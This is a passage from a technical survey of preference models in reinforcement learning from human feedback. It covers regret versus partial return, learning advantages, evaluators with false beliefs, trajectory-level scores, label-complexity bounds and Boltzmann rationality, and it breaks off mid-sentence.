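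The third situation is when segments are one step long and nobody has specified the discount factor γ. The partial return of a single step is just its reward, so the choices don't depend on γ and can't be used to infer it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives nothing now but 2 on the next step. The second action's return is 1.8 if γ is 0.9 but 0.8 if γ is 0.4, so the best action depends on γ. Language model developers usually collect single-step comparisons, treating each response as one step.

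### How people chose in a delivery game

Identifiability would be of little use if people did not judge regret, so Knox and colleagues tested whether they do. They taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van lost 1 dollar for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 dollar and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the episode. After practising, the subjects compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. For each pair, they could choose the path they preferred, say the two were the same or say they couldn't tell. After removing people who did poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

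Because the researchers had taught the subjects the reward, they could calculate each path's partial return and regret and check which predicted the choices better. On choices held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, where guessing gives 0.69. Regret's improvement over guessing was therefore about 1.7 times as large as partial return's. The losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of only roughly 54% for partial return and 57% for regret, although answers of "same" inflate both losses because no model can do better than guessing on them.

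Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the path that improved the van's position more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3). This is good evidence that partial return leaves out something people care about.

They then learned rewards from the choices and tested the resulting policies in the game. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average return was almost always higher. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. The partial return model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than random driving.

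Fitting the regret model takes more computation because V* and Q* change whenever learning adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the game again each time by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how many coins, brick squares and other features each would encounter. The best policy in the set for a candidate reward then gives an approximate optimal value. This was practical with six features in a small grid, but is harder to scale to complex tasks.

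### Mistaking advantage for reward

If partial return describes people poorly, it is surprising that it has worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both the partial return model and the regret model can be written as

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( Σ g over segment 1 − Σ g over segment 2 )

where g assigns a number to each step. If evaluators judge partial return, g is the reward. If they judge regret, g is the optimal advantage. The program that fits g is the same in both cases, so developers who think they are learning a reward may be learning an advantage function.

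On the delivery robot's grid, the optimal advantage is −3 for driving from the depot into the flower bed and 0 for every move on the route around it. Suppose a developer trains a robot using these advantages as rewards. No action earns more than 0, and every state has an action that earns 0, so the best possible return from any state is 0. The robot can achieve this only by taking an action with an advantage of 0 at every step, and these are also the optimal actions under the original reward. The optimal policies are therefore unchanged, for any discount factor.

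Advantages can even be easier to learn from than the original reward. The robot receives that reward mainly when it reaches the door, but the advantages show immediately whether a move was a mistake. In simulations on 100 grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

In practice, though, the learned numbers contain errors, and adding a constant to all of them does not change the fit. The best action in some states might then have a value of 0.2 instead of 0. If a robot can travel in a loop back to where it started and collect a positive total, it will do better by circling forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it will always try to finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. A developer can avoid this by choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without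 any reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop explanation fitted 73 of them.

One partial remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing in a final state where nothing happens and every step earns 0. Including such steps in the comparisons ties the learned numbers to a fixed zero. This brought the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. The researchers warn developers not to conclude that partial return is safe, since the learned function can still push a policy arbitrarily towards or away from ending an episode.

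The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response. If the score is a reward, this ignores the rest of the conversation, as though γ were 0. But an optimal advantage already includes the response's effect on later turns, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct for any γ. The code is identical under both readings, but the second is right only if evaluators think ahead about the conversation when they compare responses, and results from a grid game cannot show whether they do. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to unfinished chains of reasoning, proposing that people judge them by imagining how they will continue and comparing them with the best alternative.

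### Contrastive preference learning

If choices reveal advantages, developers can also learn a policy from them directly. This is the idea behind *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which uses a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for its return. The weight on variety is α. In this setting, the optimal policy gives each action a probability of exp(A*(s, a)/α). Taking logarithms gives the identity that *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) also states:

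A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

An action's advantage is therefore α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it. Substituting this into the regret model, and leaving out discounting, gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( α Σ log π(a|s) over segment 1 − α Σ log π(a|s) over segment 2 )

Suppose α is 1, and a policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two actions in another clip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.30 and 0.06, so the formula predicts that evaluators choose the first clip 0.30/(0.30 + 0.06), or 83%, of the time. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

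DPO makes a similar substitution, replacing the reward of a whole response with a ratio of probabilities, but contrastive preference learning applies to tasks with many steps. It also removes the unknown constant, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so a developer cannot raise all of them at once.

### Evaluators who don't know the best policy

The main objection to the regret model is that evaluators cannot judge how far behaviour falls short of the optimum unless they know what the optimum is. Marklund and Van Roy point out that people often build AI systems for tasks where they cannot make good decisions themselves.

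They illustrate the danger with a robot that should reach a treasure on the right side of a grid as quickly as possible. One clip shows it moving left to the edge, and another shows it moving right. An evaluator who wrongly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right may choose the first clip. A program that fits the regret model with a correct map has to find a reward that makes moving left optimal, so it assigns a high reward to the left edge and gives the robot the wrong goal.

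The bootstrapped return separates what the evaluator rewards from what they expect, because the program learns both a reward function r and a value function V, which describes the evaluator's expectations. In the example, V can be high at the left edge while r still rewards only the treasure. The developer then trains the robot on r and discards V. Similarly, a chess player may choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because they expect this to lead to a win.

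Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, some pair (r, V) reproduces the evaluator's preferences, and the r in any such pair describes what the evaluator wants. The first assumption is that some reward function describes what the evaluator wants over an endless future. The second is that the evaluator prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following from it. These imagined futures can be wrong, but the segment must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in them. The result covers tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best.

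In a simulation, two artificial evaluators were given the same goal, for a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid, but one was programmed to assume that the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the shared reward from either evaluator's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

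Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which combinations of judging and learning recover the right goals from unlimited data.

| Evaluator judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

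The safest assumption in this table is that people judge the bootstrapped return, since it is never worse than the alternatives. But it does not help when people judge regret with false beliefs, so its main advantage depends on whether people do judge the bootstrapped return. The simulation cannot show whether they do, because its evaluators were designed to follow the model.

The more recent *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that people add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate how well the policy they are watching will do from there. This estimate is Q^π(s, a) + ξ for the last state and action in the segment, where π is the policy on display and ξ is an error of at most ν. This requires evaluators to know less, because they only have to extrapolate from the behaviour they see and don't need to know the best policy.

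This difference can reverse the predicted preference. After two moves on the route around the flower bed, the delivery robot is in the middle of the grid, where the optimal value is 8. If the robot in the clip usually turns into the flowers from there, its own expected return from that point might be only 3. Ignoring discounting, its clip then scores −2 + 3 = 1, while the clip of the robot that drove straight through the flowers scores 3. The SP3O model therefore predicts that 88% of evaluators prefer the direct route, whereas the regret model predicts that 95% prefer the route around the flowers.

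SP3O is a training method that uses no reward model. It collects many judgements on each pair of clips and converts the share of votes into a difference in score. If 40 out of 50 evaluators choose the first clip, the estimated difference is log(40/10), or about 1.4. SP3O then makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely.

Assmus and colleagues use their model to work out how long segments should be. If evaluators can watch N steps in total and each segment has L steps, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

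(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν

The first term grows with L because there are fewer segments when each one is longer. The second shrinks because the evaluator's guess about the future matters less when that future is further away. In simulations with a running robot, the best length increased with the number of steps that evaluators could watch, as the formula predicts. In three robot tasks, SP3O also beat three other methods at the longest episodes for at least one segment length. A program generated all the labels from the assumed model, using the actual rewards from the rest of each episode as the estimate of the future. The results therefore support the training method but are not evidence of how people judge clips.

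The 2022 delivery study partly answers the objection about knowledge. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. Regret still predicted their choices better than partial return did, so the model can be useful even when evaluators don't know the exact optimum. But the participants had learned the game's rules and rewards shortly beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well the model would do in a task that evaluators misunderstand.

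### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that matches how they already choose. They wanted to change how people turn their goals into choices without changing the goals. Using a similar delivery game, they tried three methods: showing each clip's partial return or regret, teaching people to calculate one of these quantities, and rewording the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which reflected "better decision-making".

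| Method | Target | People (method / control) | Choices closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Teach the quantity | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Teach the quantity | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
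| Teach it, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the quantity only tests whether they can be influenced, since developers who could calculate it would already know the reward. Teaching is more practical, and it worked within the delivery game. But when people learned to calculate regret in that game and then judged clips from a new spaceship game, their choices fitted the regret model no better than the control group's did. Training on partial return did carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game was too tiring, and the subjects in that group did report more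 trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the choices of the group trained on partial return fitted partial return.

The samples were small, and the statistical tests treat each person's 50 or so choices as separate observations, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers judged improvements in the learned reward by comparing performance curves. They conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but teaching partial return in the original game made them worse, which they attribute to the model's problems with identifiability. Training people to follow a model more closely doesn't help if their choices then lack the information the program needs.

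Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are harder to control. A further experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to random places, so that regret and change in expected return were no longer the same. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to encourage them to judge the change in expected return. It had no significant effect on how well that model fitted, but it moved choices significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

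Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could also collect separate sets of choices for different preference models. In the case of a lottery, judgements of partial return would show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

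## Scoring whole trajectories instead of single steps

Partial return, regret and the other quantities that evaluators might judge in a segment are all defined using per-step rewards that do not depend on what happened earlier. Some simple instructions do not fit this assumption.

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a corridor with room A on its left and room B on its right, and an evaluator wants it to visit both rooms once, in either order. The robot has time to enter a room, return to the corridor and enter a room again. It therefore has four possible routes, AB, BA, AA and BB, and the evaluator prefers AB and BA to AA and BB. No reward for single steps can reproduce this preference. AB and BA together contain exactly the same steps as AA and BB together, so whatever the step rewards are,

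R(AB) + R(BA) = R(AA) + R(BB)

where R is the return. The two good routes cannot both score higher than both bad ones. If the data contain every pair of routes equally often, the best-fitting step rewards give all four routes the same return and predict a coin flip every time.

A policy based only on the robot's position has a similar problem, because the right move from the corridor depends on which room the robot has already visited. If the policy enters A with probability p each time, it visits both rooms with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A robot that remembers its first room can visit both every time.

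Developers can fix both problems by adding the relevant history to the state, but they have to know in advance what the robot should remember. The number of states also grows quickly. With ten rooms, each unvisited, visited once or visited more than once, there are 59,049 combinations for every position of the robot.

The alternative is to assign one reward to the whole trajectory. Such a reward can reflect any judgement about an episode, but it makes it harder to tell which action led to the preference, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A comparison of two 100-step trajectories yields one bit of information about 200 actions.

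### Embeddings and linear scores

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, set out a formal model of such judgements. An embedding φ turns each trajectory τ into a list of d numbers. The program knows the embedding but not the weights w that the evaluator gives to these numbers. The trajectory's score is the weighted sum w·φ(τ), which goes into the Bradley-Terry model:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( w·φ(τ₁) − w·φ(τ₂) )

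For the cleaning robot, one number could be 1 if it visited both rooms exactly once and 0 otherwise, and another could be the number of moves it made. With weights of 3 and −0.5, a robot that visits each room once in five moves scores 0.5, and one that visits only room A in three moves scores −1.5. The model then predicts that evaluators choose the first robot 88% of the time. If every number in the embedding were a sum over steps, as the number of moves is, the model would reduce to an ordinary step reward.

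One algorithm runs two policies in each round, and an evaluator judges which of the resulting trajectories is better. The algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the judgments so far. It picks the two of these whose expected embeddings differ most in the directions where the weights are least certain.

Pacchiano and colleagues add up how much lower the algorithm's policies score than the best policy over T rounds. Learning theorists call this shortfall regret, but it is different from the regret of a segment. If the program is given the rule for how actions change the state, the total shortfall grows roughly in proportion to d√T. The average shortfall per round is then about d/√T, so reducing it to ε takes about d²/ε² comparisons. Doubling d, the length of the embedding, quadruples the number of comparisons. Known lower bounds for a simpler problem suggest that no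 algorithm can do much better. If the program also has to estimate how actions change the state, the bound gains terms that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps, but it still grows with √T.

The bound also contains a constant that increases as choices become more certain, because near-certain choices give little information about the exact weights. The constant is one over the lowest slope of the logistic curve. One over the slope is 4 where two scores are equal and about 150 where they differ by 5.

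Computation is a more serious limitation. The best policy may depend on the whole history, and even a robot with two actions and ten steps might have to choose an action after any of 1,023 different histories. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as computationally infeasible.

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies learning from a single yes-or-no label for each episode, such as whether a robot folded a pile of clothes properly. The probability of a yes is σ(w·φ(τ)), and the goal is to succeed as often as possible. The paper's algorithm has a total shortfall over N episodes that grows with √N.

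In Chatterji and colleagues' setting, the best policy can depend on history even when the embedding is a sum over steps. Suppose a robot can finish safely, which leaves its score unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. If its score so far is 3, finishing safely succeeds 95% of the time and gambling 75%. If its score is −3, finishing safely succeeds 5% of the time and gambling 25%. Because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, the robot should gamble only if it is behind, so it has to remember its score. The problem doesn't arise in *Dueling RL*, where the goal is the average score itself. Chatterji and colleagues also give an algorithm that is practical to compute, but it requires an embedding that is a sum over steps and an environment that the program can explore thoroughly.

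These results assume that every answer follows the same weights. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows any bounded trajectory reward and has M sources label each pair. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from those of an ideal evaluator by a total of at most ω. Over K episodes, the shortfall is roughly √(K/M) + ω, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes, moving from one source to four halves the first term from 100 to 50 but leaves ω unchanged.

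### The Preference Transformer

An embedding only helps if the developer knows which facts about a trajectory matter. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a neural network to find them. They dropped the assumption that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and also the assumption that people give every step equal weight. Their preference model is

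P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( Σ wₜ rₜ over segment 1 − Σ wₜ rₜ over segment 2 )

where the reward rₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, and the importance weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, calculates both.

Because the steps are weighted, one dramatic moment can decide a comparison. If a robot walks well for nine steps, earning 1 for each, and then falls, earning −5, the clip's partial return is 4. With a weight of 0.55 on the fall and 0.05 on each other step, the clip scores −2.3.

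Kim and colleagues themselves labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset. They fitted three reward models to the same labels and used each to train policies on recorded behaviour. One was a standard step reward. Another used an LSTM, an older type of network with a memory, so its rewards could depend on history, but it weighted all steps equally. The table gives average scores over eight runs, or percentage success rates for the robot arms.

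| Tasks (four datasets each) | Step reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arms | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The advantage over step rewards was large in the mazes but uneven elsewhere. Most of the improvement in hopping and walking came from one dataset, where the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5. In one robot arm task, the step reward did better (91% against 87%).

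The Preference Transformer's scores are weaker evidence that people's judgements depend on history. It also did well when a program labelled the clips by adding up the true step rewards, so part of its advantage may come from producing rewards that are easier to learn from. People often disagreed with this program, for instance because they noticed which way the ant was heading. But the regret model can account for that without history, since an ant heading for the goal is in a better position. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

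Teaching a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump is a clear case for scoring whole trajectories, because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. With 300 comparisons, the robot learned the double backflip from the Preference Transformer's reward but not from a reward that scores each step on its own.

In the examples Kim and colleagues show, the importance weights rose sharply at critical moments, such as when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. However, they used the weights only to predict choices and trained the policies on the unweighted rewards. The policies in the main experiments also saw only the current state. These policies therefore did not directly maximise the score on which, according to the model, evaluators base their choices.

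### How many labels whole trajectories require

Developers can also collect one label per trajectory while still assuming that the reward is a sum over steps. Researchers call this outcome supervision, as opposed to process supervision, in which someone labels every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether outcome supervision needs much more data than process supervision.

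The answer depends on how well the recorded data cover the behaviour of the new policy. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step, the recorded policy took that action half the time, so the new policy takes it twice as often. But only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches the new policy's from start to finish. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would depend on the factor of a million. Jia and colleagues prove that the factor of two is what matters. If a program fits step rewards to the totals, its error in estimating a policy's value is at most proportional to

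√(H³C/n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories and C is the coverage ratio for single actions, here 2. The formula leaves out a term for the variety of reward functions under consideration.

This is surprising because errors in the step rewards could cancel out in the recorded trajectories and then reappear under a new policy. But many recorded trajectories pass through the same state, and once that state is known, what happened before it doesn't help predict what happens after it. The errors before and after the state can therefore cancel reliably only if each total is nearly constant across these trajectories, and then they also cancel for a new policy that passes through the state.

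The result extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, but the error bound then includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the highest possible return. Raising V by 1 therefore multiplies the bound by more than seven. The result also extends to DPO, but it helps little with language models that generate one token at a time, because their state is all the text so far, and covering every state means covering every trajectory.

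Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. This includes the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues showed developers may be learning by accident. A program can estimate an advantage by finishing the task many times from a given step and comparing the outcomes, which produces step rewards without labels for individual steps. Using the action's value Q as the step reward instead can lead to worse policies.

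Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how many labelled trajectories are needed to learn from a fixed dataset. If the dataset has good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy in a task of H steps takes about H⁴/ε² labelled trajectories, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With a label for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². Labelling only whole trajectories therefore requires at most about H times as many trajectories, or ten times as many in a ten-step task. Their bound for comparisons depends on H in the same way but includes additional constants from the preference model.

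This moderate increase in the data required depends on the trajectory's score being a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, like opening a combination lock. With two options at each of 20 steps, random attempts open the lock about once in a million tries, and every failure gets the same score. They prove that any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps, even when the data cover each correct action well. Labels for each step would reveal the correct options almost immediately. For scores between these extremes, they show that learning remains feasible if different step rewards lead to clearly different outcomes and the calculations that pass values back from later steps preserve those differences.

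A program that collects new trajectories as it learns faces similar limits. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for this setting. The number of trajectories it needs is proportional to H³/ε² and to a measure of how widely the available policies can spread over states and actions. The algorithm fits rewards and values together. A program that instead fits a reward model first and then uses it to explore can fail however many trajectories it collects, because it may never visit the places that would correct the model. Chen, Jia and colleagues extend the algorithm to comparisons, with a similar guarantee. They also construct a two-step task in which the reward for a step is a curved function of a weighted sum of d features. Learning this task from outcomes takes a number of trajectories exponential in d, whereas about d²/ε² are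 enough with step rewards.

Developers often start with existing comparisons and can collect only a few new ones. Agnihotri and colleagues designed a method for this situation. It assumes that a trajectory's embedding is a sum over steps. The method uses the old comparisons to estimate which rewards and environments are plausible. It then repeatedly draws two plausible combinations of reward and environment at random, runs the best policy for each and asks the evaluator to compare the resulting trajectories. After K new comparisons, the expected shortfall of the final policy is at most proportional to 1/√K. This bound falls rapidly with the number of old comparisons if the evaluator who made them was reliable and knew the true reward well. In two simulated control tasks, the method beat two earlier ones, including *Dueling RL*. However, *Dueling RL* received none of the old comparisons, so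 its result is less informative.

### Comparing whole conversations

Trajectory comparisons suit conversations because the value of a reply often depends on what follows. If a user asks a vague question, a chatbot can answer immediately or ask for details. An evaluator who sees only that turn cannot tell whether the details will lead to a better answer. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares complete conversations.

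In the experiments in "Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback", one language model acted as a teacher and another as a student with particular learning habits. One teacher learned from a Bradley-Terry reward model of whole conversations. Another learned from comparisons of single replies, for which the judge considered each reply's likely effect on the rest of the conversation. A third used the paper's own method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), which drops the Bradley-Terry model and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

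| Judge's preference | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation reward over single-reply reward | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO over single-reply reward | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO over whole-conversation reward | 71% | 86% |

The top row is the fairest test of trajectory-level feedback because both teachers used a Bradley-Terry reward. The gain was small for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. In another test, the single-reply judge could see how the conversation continued after each option. A different judge still preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations 59% of the time. Lang and colleagues suspect that such continuations become misleading as training changes how the teacher would continue.

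All the judges were language models, and the main one, Gemini Ultra, also provided the preferences for training. The experiment therefore shows that whole-conversation comparisons helped the teachers produce conversations that Gemini chose more often. It does not show that people would prefer those conversations or could compare long ones reliably.

In a second task, a simulated car dealer had to sell at the highest price, so the true reward was known. Training on the price itself gave an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 58.6 using a preference model learned from comparisons of whole conversations, and a Bradley-Terry reward model reached 53.2. At least in this task, MTPO did about as well with comparisons as training on numerical rewards did.

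### Expressiveness and data

A more expressive score is only slightly harder to learn if the developer knows which fact about the history matters. Adding an eleventh number to an embedding of ten, to record whether the robot visited both rooms once, raises the d² in the *Dueling RL* estimate by 21%. Without such guidance, the program has far more to learn. With two actions at each of 20 steps, giving every sequence of actions its own score would mean learning more than a million scores. Even with the right embedding, random behaviour may almost never satisfy a demanding condition, so evaluators would have few successes to choose.

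For tasks with delayed consequences, it is sensible to start by comparing whole trajectories while still fitting a sum of step rewards. Evaluators then don't have to guess what happens after a clip ends, and the extra data needed grows only moderately with task length if coverage is good and returns stay within a narrow range. Rewards that depend on history are justified when step rewards demonstrably fail, as they did with the double backflip.

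## Reading noise as a degree of rationality

Whether a preference model scores single steps or whole trajectories, it also has to allow for evaluators who sometimes choose the worse option. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with a probability that is exponential in the option's value. For two options with scores s(A) and s(B),

P(A ≻ B) = e^(βs(A)) / [e^(βs(A)) + e^(βs(B))] = σ(β[s(A) − s(B)])

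The rationality parameter β extends the Bradley-Terry model by setting how reliably an evaluator picks the better option. At β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and as β grows their error rate approaches zero. With a score difference of 1, they pick the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

The assumption is also standard in research on learning goals from demonstrations. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report that early researchers assumed demonstrators act optimally and that several groups then converged on the Boltzmann model, in which a demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The same formula covers a supervisor who can stop a robot at any point. Suppose the delivery robot is about to drive through the flower bed. Stopping it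 at once gives a partial return of 0, stopping it among the flowers gives −6, and letting it reach the door gives 3. With β = 1, the model predicts that 95% of supervisors let it finish.

### Scale and reliability

Because β multiplies the score difference, one can estimate only their product from evaluators' choices. A 73% win rate fits both a difference of 1 at β = 1 and a difference of 0.2 at β = 5. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 73% more precise. Developers often leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1. In effect, they define one unit of reward as the difference at which evaluators choose the better option 73% of the time.

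If the same β applies to every comparison, this choice of unit changes the effect of a KL penalty but not which behaviour scores highest. Suppose two groups of evaluators have the same preferences, but one has a β of 1 and the other a β of 5. A reward model fitted to the second group's choices has score gaps five times as large, so the same penalty weight τ restrains the policy only a fifth as much. If τ = 0.5 and one response is better than another by 1 on the first group's scale, optimising against the first group's reward model multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7, while optimising against the second group's multiplies them by about 22,000. Developers can correct this by adjusting τ.

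No single adjustment works if β differs between comparisons. Suppose specialists with a β of 5 judge medical answers and hurried volunteers with a β of 1 judge poems. An improvement of the same real value then adds five times as much to a medical answer's score as to a poem's.

### Inferring the strength of a preference from mistakes

Under this model, developers infer the size of a preference from how often people err. They infer that two options have nearly equal scores if evaluators split almost evenly, and that the gap is large if almost everyone agrees. This makes sense when people make mistakes because they hardly care which option wins, but people also make mistakes because a difference is hard to see.

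Suppose 99% of evaluators prefer an answer without a glaring spelling mistake, but only 55% prefer an answer with the correct dose of a drug, because few of them know the dose. With β = 1, the first preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and the second to a gap of 0.2. Correcting the spelling therefore raises the score 23 times as much as correcting the dose, so a policy that maximises the average score would fix one spelling mistake even if that meant getting 22 doses wrong.

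More careful evaluators would not necessarily solve this problem, because an evaluator who never errs reveals only the order of the segments, not the size of the gaps between their returns. Error-free choices therefore cannot identify a reward under the partial return model. Wider gaps always fit such choices better, so the final sizes of the gaps depend on when and how the developer stops training.

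### The error floor

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the gap widens. At a gap of 10 with β = 1, an evaluator should choose the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people lose concentration or press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time changes the formula to

P(A ≻ B) = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(s(A) − s(B))

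Half of the random answers favour the better option by luck, so the error rate levels off at 5%.

This floor limits the effect of mistaken answers on the reward model. Without it, a wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 produces a loss of 10 and a gradient close to the maximum, which pushes the two scores together. With the floor, the loss cannot exceed 3, and the gradient on that pair falls to less than a thousandth of the maximum.

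The floor also changes the inferred strength of preferences, especially when evaluators nearly agree.

| Share choosing A | Inferred gap without a floor | Inferred gap with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 97% | 3.48 | No finite gap fits |

A 94% win rate could therefore mean a strong preference with occasional lapses or a weaker preference without them. Developers could estimate the floor from pairs where one option is obviously better, such as a robot walking and one lying on its back. A constant floor still assumes that all evaluators lapse equally often on every kind of pair.

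### Estimating β

Developers can't separate β from the scale of the reward using choices alone. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a known reward and asking them to judge or act according to it. If two options differ by 2 points and a person picks the better one 80% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39, so β is about 0.69. The program then uses this estimate when it learns an unknown reward from the same person.

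The experiments used simulated people in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The program estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates. When the simulated people were very unreliable, estimating β worked much better than setting it to 1, and almost as well as knowing its true value. The fixed list of candidates matters because the program could not freely rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong β, as a neural network can.

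Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a program starts with equal probability on two rewards, one under which A is better by 1 and one under which B is better by 1. A is better, but the evaluator picks B by mistake. If the program uses a β of 1, the true reward still has a probability of 27% after this choice. With a β of 5, that probability falls to 0.7%. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when no good estimate is available. They add that a low guess is safe even with a perfect evaluator, because the true reward always remains among those that fit best. That claim is too strong, because if the true scores are 1 and 0, scores of 2 and 0 make the same choice more probable at any positive β.

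The most useful kind of feedback also depends on β. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when people were unreliable. An unreliable demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a program can select two trajectories that are informative to compare.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. A study of seven people playing a grid game is weak evidence, and it is unclear how to use this method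 for chatbots. A developer would have to give people a known standard for good answers, then assume they apply their own standards just as reliably. In further simulations of people with systematic biases, estimating β helped with some biases but not with others.

Response times are another possible source of information. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. If v is the strength of the preference and a is the amount of evidence the person requires, then

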